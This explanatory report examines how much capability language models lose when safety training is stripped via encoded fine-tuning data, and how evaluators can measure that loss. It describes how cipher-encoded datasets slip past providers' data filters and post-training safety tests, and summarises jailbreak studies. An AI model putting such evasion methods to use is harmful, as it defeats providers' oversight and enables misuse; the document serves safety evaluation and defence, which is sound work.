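# How Much Capability a Language Model Loses When Its Safety Training Is Removed Through Encoded Fine-Tuning Data

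## What encoded fine-tuning is and why its cost matters

Encoded fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples written in a code instead of ordinary language. Researchers study it because it can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, using examples that look meaningless to the software that checks them. A model usually performs worse when it reads and answers in the code than when it uses ordinary language. The size of that loss affects how dangerous the resulting model is, and therefore what a company has to do before it lets customers train its models.

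### Fine-tuning as a service

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous amount of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. Each example shifts the weights slightly, making similar answers more likely. Someone who wants a model to sort customer complaints might supply a few hundred complaints, each with the right label. They could instead put some examples in every prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, fine-tuning allows more examples than a prompt can hold and makes later prompts shorter, and therefore cheaper and faster.

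Customers cannot fine-tune most leading commercial models on their own machines, because the companies do not release the weights. Some companies instead offer a fine-tuning API (application programming interface), which lets a customer upload examples and use a version of the provider's model trained on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer builds a set of examples, uploads it, starts a training job on a chosen model and tests the result. The minimum is ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100.

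OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations have since used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. They use such services for classification, specialised translation, output in a fixed format, and distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one. Google made fine-tuning of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, while OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages. The last stage is scheduled to end on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

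### Safety training and the checks around it

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. The provider therefore trains it further before release, first on example conversations and then with human feedback, where people judge the model's answers and it learns to give more of the kind they prefer. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

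The provider does not repeat the expensive feedback stage after each customer's job. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences in this area, points out that this arrangement assumes the model's refusals will survive whatever the customer trains on. They often don't, because the customer's examples adjust the same weights that produce the refusals, and nothing in an ordinary job rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Harmless data from a specialised field can weaken refusals by accident, and a small share of harmful examples in the upload makes the damage worse.

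So providers run safety checks, usually at two points. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both. Software first scores the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, a second program holds simulated conversations with the model, and Microsoft blocks deployment if too many of the answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including harassment, propaganda and advice on committing illicit acts, and does not deploy a model that fails too many test cases in any one category.

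The first check works well on plain text. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a harmful dataset was submitted without encoding, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of it and the service rejected the job. But some customers have complained about rejections. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said that a file rejected as unsafe was "clean, fully policy-compliant". A complaint in the same thread was about a dataset that the service blocked a month after the customer had put time and money into it. Outsiders cannot tell whether these complaints were justified, but a provider that tightens the filter will get more of them, which limits how strict the filter can be.

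### Text that a filter cannot read

An encoded channel is an exchange in which the request, the answer or both are in code. One simple code moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "the sky is blue" becomes "gur fxl vf oyhr". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the meaning in a few seconds.

A content filter is a model trained on labelled examples of ordinary language. It learns which words and phrasings tend to go with violence or fraud, and scores new text by its resemblance to them. "Gur fxl vf oyhr", which is "The sky is blue" with each letter shifted 13 places, resembles neither the harmless examples nor the harmful ones. This code is common on the internet, so a large model used as a filter may well be able to read it, and Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 reliably flagged harmful conversations in the simple codes of some earlier research.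 It did far worse with an unfamiliar code. GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers they collected from a model without its safety training, but nearly all of the same answers once they were decoded.

A provider that refused all data that does not look like normal language would turn away a good deal of legitimate business. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a study of possible defences, notes that protein research is an established use of these services. A protein sequence is a long string of letters with no words in it. Halawi and colleagues argue more generally that nobody has a definition of "normal" data that includes all harmless data.

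The subject of this report goes back to a 2024 study in which a team from Berkeley and MIT showed that encoded data could undo GPT-4's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning API. OpenAI had given the team early access under its external red-teaming programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, and the team gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before publishing. Only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4 at the time, so the public could not have repeated the experiment.

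This was troubling for a provider because both of the usual checks found nothing wrong. The filter did not flag the training data, and the finished model still refused every harmful request the team made in plain English. Later work on defences responds to this problem. For instance, in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler (2025) gives an automated auditor the dataset and the model from before and after training, hoping that the three together will reveal what a filter or a standard safety test misses.

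### How much protection is a worse model?

A jailbreak is any method that gets a safety-trained model to answer questions its training taught it to refuse. Whatever the jailbreak, the model may answer readily but get the answer wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight jailbreaks to get round the refusals and measured how often the model answered at all and, separately, how often its answers were correct.

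The study's "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost. If B is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and J is the accuracy of the answers obtained through the jailbreak, the tax is (B − J) / B. A model that normally gets 80 questions in 100 right but gets 60 right under the jailbreak has lost 20 of its 80 correct answers, a tax of 25%. This report calls the same quantity the capability cost. In the mathematics tests, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but the capability cost ranged from almost nothing to 92% depending on the method. None of the eight methods used a code (the closest was translation into other languages), so the study shows that a capability cost can exist and how to calculate it, but not how large it is in an encoded channel.

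Other evidence also suggests that models perform worse when they work with disguised text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters that guard a model's inputs and outputs, tried two attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that break up the request and disguise the answer. It measured their effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which the model normally scores 74.2%. Both attacks lowered the score substantially, though by quite different amounts. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* had to drop two of the codes it first planned to test, because the model could not write harmful answers in them even after fine-tuning.

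One can argue from results like these that the loss of capability limits the danger. The misuse that worries providers most, such as work towards a biological weapon, takes many steps, and an error in one can ruin the rest. A novice who needs the model's help would also struggle to notice its mistakes. If so, a provider can count the capability loss as one protection among several, and a model that loses a third of its ability when it works in encoded text is less of a threat than one would expect from its plain-text scores.

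Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reject that reasoning because the loss is shrinking too fast to rely on. At Anthropic, they tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used codes, on five of the company's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when it could think at maximum length before answering. They recommend that safety cases not depend on a meaningful loss. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Two years earlier, Halawi and colleagues had also found that the stronger model lost less. GPT-4 kept a substantial part of its ability in a newly learned code, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell almost to the level of guessing.

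The two positions contradict each other less than it may seem, because the capability loss can be real for one model and one encoding but nearly gone in the next generation. A provider needs to know how much capability is lost in the particular model it means to open to customers, and whether what remains is better than what anyone can get elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have no filter on the training data, so a commercial model that performs worse in encoded text than a free one does in plain text adds little to the danger. GPT-4 did not meet that condition in 2024, because even in encoded text it outscored Llama 2 70B, then a leading open-weight model.

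### Codes learned in training and codes described in a prompt

Zhu and colleagues and Halawi and colleagues used different procedures, and most of the evidence on encoded channels clearly belongs to one or the other. Zhu and colleagues studied prompting, in which the message itself introduces the code. The model's weights are unchanged and its safety training is still in place, so the jailbreak has to get around that training in every conversation. Halawi and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which the model learns the code from examples. This training changes the model's weights, and its refusals no longer work in the encoded channel.

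Fine-tuning makes a large difference to which codes a model can use. In the 2024 study, ordinary GPT-4 could not decode the encoded text even with 25 examples in its prompt, but the fine-tuned version could hold conversations in it. Testing the unmodified model on encoded text would have put the capability loss near 100%, which is far too high for the fine-tuned model that a customer could obtain.

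Figures from prompted jailbreaks may be higher or lower than the capability loss from encoded fine-tuning, probably depending on the model and the code, so an evaluator can't treat them as an upper limit. They may be too high because a prompted jailbreak often includes long instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss grows with the amount of text a jailbreak adds to the question, and a model that already knows the code needs much less of this text. But training on a narrow set of examples may also make a model worse at everything else. Halawi and colleagues saw a slight drop in performance that they thought might have this cause.

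The fine-tuning evidence also comes from older models. Halawi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the prompting experiments include much newer systems, partly because anyone with access to a model can prompt it but can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. Providers tend to offer fine-tuning later for their stronger models. In Microsoft's list of models for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 is generally available and GPT-5 is only in private preview. The best evidence that the capability loss is disappearing therefore comes from models that were given a code in a prompt. Applying it to fine-tuning services assumes that the same trend holds for codes learned in training.

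## Where the capability is lost: reading, reasoning, writing and training

A model that answers a question in an encoded channel has to read the question, work out an answer and write it in the code, and it can fail at each step. The fine-tuning that taught it the code may also have made it worse at everything, including questions in plain text. A single benchmark score from the encoded channel combines these four losses. They have different causes, so one may disappear in the next model while another remains.

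Small failure rates add up across the steps. Suppose a model reads 95% of questions correctly, reasons correctly on 80% of those, and writes 97% of the resulting answers without a serious error. It then gets 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 74%, of the questions right. Perfect reading would raise that to only 78%, while perfect reasoning would raise it to 92%. An evaluator who knows only the 74% can't tell which improvement would help more.

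To pull the losses apart, the evaluator can run the same harmless benchmark five times and change one thing between runs.

| Run | Model | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Cause of any drop from the run above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text | (baseline) |
| 2 | Fine-tuned | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text | Damage from training |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | Encoded | Plain text | Plain text | Misreading |
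| 4 | Fine-tuned | Encoded | Encoded | Plain text | Reasoning in the code |
| 5 | Fine-tuned | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Errors in writing |

Runs 3 and 4 don't work on some fine-tuned models. A model that has only been trained to answer encoded prompts with encoded responses may do so regardless of its instructions, and the evaluator then needs a substitute test for that step.

### Misreading the request

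Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model a number for each one. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the usual kind of tokenizer gets its vocabulary. It starts from single bytes (in English text, one byte is one character), finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of writing, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and repeats. A frequent word such as "blue" therefore tends to end up as one token. Shifting each of its letters 13 places in the alphabet gives "oyhr", which hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, so the tokenizer has to build it from fragments, perhaps "oy" and "hr".

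A model reads an encoded request as more pieces than the same request in plain text, and those pieces were rarer in training or rarely appeared in that order. The extra length takes more computation and fills more of the model's context window. The model also has to work out the meaning from fragments that mean nothing on their own.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of odd splitting alone by keeping the text in plain English and changing only how it was split, either at random or into single characters. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 20 benchmarks. With single characters, Qwen 2.5 kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 kept 62.0%. Random splitting, which leaves some longer pieces, did less harm. Performance on a few tasks improved. For example, Llama 3.1 got better at counting letters and at describing what a piece of code does.

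The models that did best on ordinary text also lost least, which suggests that this part of the loss will shrink as models improve. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found large differences between languages and tasks, and concluded that robustness does not simply come with a stronger model. There is also reason to expect more damage when a model answers in code. The models in *Broken Tokens?* answered in normal tokens, and they held up better when they could write freely than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the normal text the models had just written helped them, and a model that answers in code has no such text to draw on.

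Besides handling the way encoded text is split, the model has to know what the code stands for. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this separately in *ICL CIPHERS* by swapping whole tokens for other, equally common ones, so that "school" might become "apple". They gave six models some solved examples and then a new question. In one version, every token kept the same replacement throughout, so a model could in principle work out the swaps. In the other, the replacement changed at random each time, which made the swaps impossible to work out. Guesses from the untouched words help in both versions, so the difference between the two scores measures decoding.

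The gap was small but fairly consistent. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B could tell positive from negative Amazon reviews 72.3% of the time with consistent swaps and 64.7% with random ones. After 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. The gap nearly disappeared on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and it was no larger for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama than for the 8-billion one. These are older models learning from a prompt, and a model fine-tuned on a code should decode much better. The random version is still worth copying as a control, because a model that cannot read an encoded question may score above chance by using its length, punctuation or digits. Testing the model on an irreversibly scrambled copy of the benchmark measures how far above chance these cues take it.

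Hints can also mislead an evaluator. *Rashid* (2026) gave a model enciphered sentences in languages such as Hindi, Turkish and French, along with word meanings, and asked it to identify the language, undo the cipher and translate. For these three languages, the model consistently guessed English. It often worked from the supplied meanings and made little attempt to decipher the text.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of reading encoded text. It contains 262 short texts of the kind people want to keep private, such as medical and bank records, each written in nine codes, for a total of 2,358 problems. A model saw three encoded texts with their solutions and had to decode a fourth without a single wrong character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 45.1%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 40.6%. The later of two GPT-4o versions scored 6.4%.

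Those scores are badly out of date. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took six hours to solve a coded letter from 1809 that no one had solved in two centuries. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the same model breaking a message from the German Enigma machine after writing its own simulator and code-breaking software. These results don't show how reliably the model would read a thousand encoded exam questions at the first attempt, without hours of work or the use of programs.

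The way the older models failed is probably more useful now than how often they did:

- **Near misses.** Li and colleagues also scored similarity, which is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections an answer needs divided by the length of the longer text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.93, which works out at about 0.87 for the answers it got wrong.
- **Guessing from context.** Models often put a synonym where the original word should have been, having decoded part of a sentence and filled in the rest. When the researchers took 40 predictable texts and added odd abbreviations and stray punctuation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59.2% to 25.1%.
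- **Numbers.** On texts full of figures, the same model fell from 64.5% to 25.4% when the code covered digits as well as letters.
- **Length.** o1 decoded 47.6% of texts averaging 70 characters and 34.4% of those averaging 182. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed.
- **Not knowing the rule.** An explanation of the code raised DeepSeek-R1 by 31.8 percentage points but Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 5.3. A fine-tuned model has already learned the rule, so *CipherBank* probably overstates its trouble with reading.

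In a transcript, misreading often appears as a fluent, sensible answer to a slightly different question, one in which a name or quantity has changed. If run 3 is impossible, the evaluator can ask the model, in a separate conversation, to write the encoded question in plain text, and then compare the result with the original. The conversation has to be separate because writing the question in plain text first makes it easier for the model to answer. Names and numbers are worth scoring separately, since the model can seldom guess them from context.

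### Reasoning while keeping to the code

Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, because each step becomes input for the next. If the steps have to be encoded, the model must solve the problem and encode its text at the same time, and a misspelt intermediate result can make every later step wrong.

Restricting a model to one language as it reasons can reduce its accuracy, even when it knows both of the languages it would otherwise use well. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that switches between Chinese and English as it reasons. When the researchers gave it mathematics problems in Chinese and forced it to stay in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that models did clearly worse when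 they reasoned only in Korean, and usually did best when they reasoned in English but kept names and key terms in Korean. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) likewise reports that controlling the language a model reasons in reduces its accuracy.

There are exceptions. Mixing languages seemed to hurt QwQ on fill-in-the-blank questions from Chinese university entrance exams. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their answers to questions in other scripts. The effect seems to depend on whether the restriction moves a model towards or away from the language it reasons best in, and a code presumably always moves it away. *All Code, No Thought*, which covers 28 codes and up to ten models, reports that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when a model reasons in encoded text.

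The most visible sign of this loss in a transcript is a slip back into ordinary language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that several small reasoning models had more trouble keeping to the required language as problems got harder, while models without reasoning training stayed fairly stable. Letting the models reason in any language did not fix this. On the hardest problems, one 7-billion-weight model still gave fewer than 90% of its final answers in the required language for six of the eight languages tested. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how to count an encoded answer that switches to plain text. The answer may well be correct, but the model did not produce it in the encoding, so counting it as a success makes the capability loss look smaller than it is.

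Run 4 measures this loss only if the evaluator knows where the model reasoned. Many current models reason at length before the visible answer, and outsiders may see only a summary of that reasoning. A model that reasons in plain text and encodes only its conclusion should avoid most of the loss. If the reasoning is hidden, the evaluator can at least compare runs with reasoning switched on and off.

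Language models also perform much worse when they have to program in an unfamiliar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems in each of five rare programming languages, including Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python. The best score in any of the rare languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and error messages after each. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The gap between Python and the rare languages can't be used to estimate the loss from encoding, because a programmer in these languages must build the whole solution from a few primitive commands, while an encoding only changes how a finished sentence looks.

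Sharma and Chopra then sorted GPT-5.4's failures by whether the program ran. In Whitespace and the two other rarest languages, 70–100% of its programs failed before running, so the model had not mastered the languages' basic rules. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which are a little less rare, only 15–20% failed that way, and 35–60% ran but gave the wrong output. An evaluator can sort encoded answers in a similar way, checking first whether an answer decodes into readable language and then whether it is right.

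These results come from models that had to write the code themselves. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (2026) tested six coding agents that could edit files and run programs, using four of the same languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code, and they did much worse when the researchers forbade this. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems with these tools, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a commentary on the study. So a capability loss measured without tools may be far too high for a model that has them, and researchers should report which tools the model could use whenever they publish a figure.

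### Errors in writing the answer

A model can have the right answer and still misspell it when encoding it. Gross, Kaya and colleagues, in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2025), tested this with 15 common English words and ten codes. In one task the model had to encode a given word, and in the other it had to encode the word that fitted a short definition. The researchers told the models not to reason first and accepted only perfect spelling. GPT-5 got 299 of the 300 prompts right. Three small open-weight models did far worse: Qwen 3 8B got 66, Gemma 2 9B got 53 and Llama 3.1 8B got 20. Many of Llama's and Gemma's errors were off by one or two characters.

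The team then examined the layers through which the small models process text. They used the logit lens, which estimates the token a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When Llama had to encode "water", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. It split into pieces at layer 28, and the coded characters appeared only in the last two layers. Qwen showed a similar pattern, as did Gemma in some tasks. In one code, however, Gemma went straight to the encoded characters, with no English stage that the researchers could see.

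This evidence covers only single words and prompts that the models had answered correctly. It suggests that a model often finds the answer before spelling it. If so, a garbled answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Fang and colleagues used the same technique on Llama and found weaker signs that the model was decoding their swapped words internally.

How much spelling errors matter depends on the scoring. Suppose a model gets one character in a thousand wrong, with each error independent of the others. The chance that a 1,000-character answer contains no errors is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so a test that requires an exact match would fail the other 63%. Yet the average answer has only one wrong character, and about 98% have three or fewer, so a person could read nearly all of them without trouble. A single wrong character can still cause a serious mistake if it is in a dosage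 or a computer program. Real errors probably come in clusters, because a model continues from whatever it has just written, including its errors. In that case, at the same average error rate, more answers would be perfect and a few would be much worse.

When a model makes mistakes writing encoded text, the decoded output has doubled or missing letters, wrong digits, and passages that start well and trail off into nonsense. To isolate this loss, the evaluator can give the model a finished answer in plain text and ask only for the encoded version, which rules out errors from misreading an encoded question or from faulty reasoning. The supplied answers should be as long as those the benchmark requires. Multiple-choice tests barely detect this loss because the model has to write only one letter.

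### Damage from the fine-tuning itself

The slight drop that Halawi and colleagues saw after fine-tuning resembles a loss reported in work on natural languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* notes that extended training in Korean degrades the original strengths of models built mainly on English. Encoded text differs more from a model's earlier training data than Korean does, which might make the damage worse. But a customer's fine-tuning job is usually much smaller than the training needed to teach a model a language, which should limit the damage.

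This damage shows up in plain text, so difficulty with the code can't explain it. The fine-tuned model may get facts wrong that the original knew, or ignore part of an instruction. It may also give much shorter answers. A model trained on brief answers can learn to skip its working, and it may recover much of its score when the prompt asks for each step. An evaluator who finds a drop between runs 1 and 2 should repeat both with that request before concluding that the model has lost the ability.

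Comparing those two runs shows the size of the damage but not its cause. To find the cause, the evaluator needs to fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same number of harmless examples in plain text. If this copy loses as much on plain-text questions as the one that learned the code, the loss comes from fine-tuning in general and probably affects ordinary customers of the service too.

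## How to measure the loss

To measure this loss, an evaluator has to choose a baseline model, a set of tasks, a scoring method and a rule for handling refusals. Published studies differ on all four, so their figures are hard to compare. The rule for refusals alone can change the measured loss from 6% to 44%.

### The baseline

The sensible baseline for a model fine-tuned on encoded data is the original model's score on the same questions in plain text. Using the fine-tuned model's own plain-text score as the baseline would leave out any damage from the training, which a provider has to count to know how much of the model's ability a customer could use.

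The original model can't serve as a baseline for questions it refuses. It would score close to zero on requests for help with a weapon, for example, so any jailbreak would seem to make it more capable. The evaluator instead needs a copy of the same model without safety training, which developers call a helpful-only model. Outsiders can rarely get one, and Nikolić and colleagues end their study of the jailbreak tax by suggesting that developers give researchers access.

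Apart from the encoding, the two runs should be as alike as possible, with the same reasoning effort, the same tools and the same care over prompts. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, tried the same ten prompt styles with and without each jailbreak and kept the best score in each case.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a probability p of success in one attempt, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a method with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance over 90 attempts, even though the method itself hasn't improved. Similarly, on a capability test, a model that guesses blindly on a four-option question has a 76% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in five attempts.

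Limits on answer length are easy to overlook, and they can inflate the measured loss. Encoded text takes more tokens than plain text, so a limit that plain answers never reach may cut encoded ones off before the conclusion. This lowers the benchmark score in a way that a higher limit would have prevented.

### Why harmless questions make better tests

It is hard to measure the loss by asking a model forbidden questions and grading its answers, because few people can judge such answers and publishing an answer key would be dangerous. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, avoided that danger by choosing forbidden questions that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour, but questions that easy reveal little about whether a model could help with something hard.

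Harmless questions with known answers avoid both problems. A program can mark thousands of them, nobody has to write down anything dangerous, and the original model will answer them, so it can serve as the baseline. The evaluator has to assume that a loss on harmless tasks predicts a similar loss on harmful ones. This seems reasonable where the tasks require the same skills, such as planning a long laboratory procedure or working out quantities. It could still fail, for example if leftover safety training makes the model's answers vaguer on dangerous subjects. A provider with a helpful-only model can check the assumption on a small set of harmful questions.

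The questions also need to be neither too easy nor too hard. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, solved 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A current model could lose much of its ability and still solve nearly all of them, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the code caused no loss. If the questions are so hard that the baseline model fails most of them, its score can hardly fall any further.

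The test also needs enough questions to measure the loss precisely. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the fine-tuned model scores 76% in the encoded channel, a loss of 5% of the original score. With 200 questions, and treating the runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about −5% to 15%, so the evaluator can't say that there was a loss. With 1,000 questions, it runs from about 0.5% to 9.5%. Comparing the two models question by question usually narrows the interval, because the hard questions tend to be hard for both.

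### Making models refuse arithmetic

Harmless questions can't directly measure the capability lost to most jailbreaks, because a model that already answers arithmetic questions has no refusal for the jailbreak to bypass. Nikolić and colleagues therefore first made their models refuse mathematics or biology. They used 1,000 problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

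The simplest way to produce refusals was to instruct the model not to answer questions on the chosen subject in its system prompt, the text it receives before the user's first message. The jailbreaks could not alter this instruction. With it, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems, but the 8-billion-weight version refused only 69.5%. The team also fine-tuned these two models on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 questions paired with refusals, after which both refused about 95% of the mathematics problems.

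The test of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the safety training the model already had. GPT-4o reworded GSM8K problems to be about bombs, poison or drug trafficking but kept the numbers and the logic, so "1 + 1" might become "1 bomb + 1 bomb". The resulting dataset is called EvilMath, and Claude refused 92.8% of its problems.

A model might get an EvilMath problem wrong only because the wording is odd or GPT-4o garbled the question. As a control, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the problems again, this time with things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the ordinary GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn ones, so anyone comparing EvilMath directly with GSM8K would probably have attributed errors caused by the rewording to jailbreaks. An evaluator who copies this design should run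 the control again after choosing the questions, because the model will have solved some of them by luck.

The eight jailbreaks included a contrary instruction, further fine-tuning, long lists of examples, translation and rewriting by another model. How much a jailbreak reduced the model's capability had little to do with how often it got past the refusals. In one set-up, long lists of examples got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but those answers were about as accurate as normal. Some of the rewriting methods got past the refusals nearly every time but made the answers much less accurate. One of these methods caused the largest loss, the 92% on mathematics.

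The wrong answers could look competent. In a problem about two workers' pay, the correct difference was 20 kilograms of goods. The jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation, but it split the shipments between pay rates unnecessarily and got 7.

The researchers ruled out in two ways the possibility that the models had lost their ability when they learned to refuse, before any jailbreak. First, they tested the models on subjects that were still allowed and found no significant change. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics and 84.6% after. Second, where the refusals came from an instruction, a contrary instruction restored full accuracy.

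Four of the results bear on encoded fine-tuning.

- **Fine-tuning.** Training the model on ordinary questions and answers from the forbidden subject removed the refusals and largely preserved accuracy. This suggests that undoing refusals need not cost much in itself, and that any large loss after encoded fine-tuning comes from the code or from that particular training data. The test was a favourable one, though, since the model was practising the very subject it then had to answer questions on.
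- **Translation.** The languages were Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. On the hardest level of MATH, translation cost Llama 3.1 70B more than 40% of its accuracy. The model normally solved 44.5% of these problems, so fewer than 27% remained. A code resembles an unfamiliar language in some respects, but a model has at least read some Swahili in its original training.
- **Larger models.** The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 had similarly high capability costs for most jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues later found that stronger Claude models lose less.
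- **Harder problems.** The capability cost did not clearly rise with difficulty. The rewriting methods did the most damage on school mathematics, the easiest of the sets.

The jailbreaks may explain why size made so little difference. When another model rewrites a question, it can drop a number or change what the question asks, and then no model can answer correctly. The researchers knew this and also tested a version in which the rewriting model was told not to change the question. Encoding preserves all of the information for a model that can read the code, so the 92% is a poor guide to how much capability a model loses through encoding.

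The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku on EvilMath was 26%. This was the only test that used a company's real safety training. Two of the jailbreaks got answers to more than 99% of the questions.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

The capability cost is (B − J) / B, where the accuracy J covers only the questions that the model answered. This separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak works. A method that rarely works still has a capability cost of zero if J equals B, and its success rate is reported as a separate number.

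Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the original model gets 800 right, a baseline of 80%. In the encoded channel, the fine-tuned model refuses 400 questions and answers 600, of which it gets 450 right. Its accuracy on those 600 is 75%, so the capability loss is (80 − 75) / 80, or about 6%. If the evaluator counts refusals as errors, accuracy is 45% and the loss is (80 − 45) / 80, or about 44%.

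Neither figure is quite right as a measure of lost capability. The 44% figure combines unwillingness to answer with inability. The 6% figure compares the original model's score on all 1,000 questions with the fine-tuned model's score on the 600 it answered, which may have been mainly the easier ones. If the original model got 540 of those 600 right, the proper baseline is 90%, and the loss is (90 − 75) / 90, or about 17%.

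| Treatment of refusals | Baseline | Encoded channel | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80% of 1,000 | 75% of 600 | 6% |
| Counted as errors | 80% of 1,000 | 45% of 1,000 | 44% |
| Left out, same questions in both runs | 90% of 600 | 75% of 600 | 17% |

The last of these is usually the best measure of lost ability, and it takes no extra work if the evaluator has kept the answers to individual questions. It is best reported with the share of refusals, because a model that refuses 40% of the time is a problem for someone who needs 20 answers in a row, even if its answers are excellent. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, count correct answers as a share of the whole benchmark, so refusals raise their figures for lost ability.

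In an encoded channel, many failures are neither refusals nor wrong answers. The text may decode into nonsense, stop halfway or lack a final answer. Nikolić and colleagues required answers in a fixed format, and a program that applies such a rule strictly would exclude unreadable answers from the score along with refusals. A model that garbled half its answers and got the rest right would then appear to have lost no capability. It is safer to sort responses into refusals, unreadable answers, wrong answers and right answers, and to count the unreadable ones as errors. A fine-tuned model should seldom refuse harmless questions anyway, so most of the missing answers are likely to be garbled.

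### Allowing for guesses

A model that guesses at random will get about 25% on a test with four options per question. Suppose the original model scores 45% on such a test and the fine-tuned model scores 25% in the encoded channel. The fine-tuned model is doing no better than guessing, so the test provides no evidence that it has kept any of its ability, even though its score is 56% of the original's.

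A chance-corrected score counts from the level of guessing instead of from zero:

chance-corrected score = (score − guessing level) / (100% − guessing level)

The 45% becomes 20 / 75, or about 27%, and the 25% becomes zero. The capability loss is therefore 100%, compared with 44% before the correction. Dividing the drop in percentage points by the difference between the baseline and the guessing level, here 20 / 20, gives the same result in one step.

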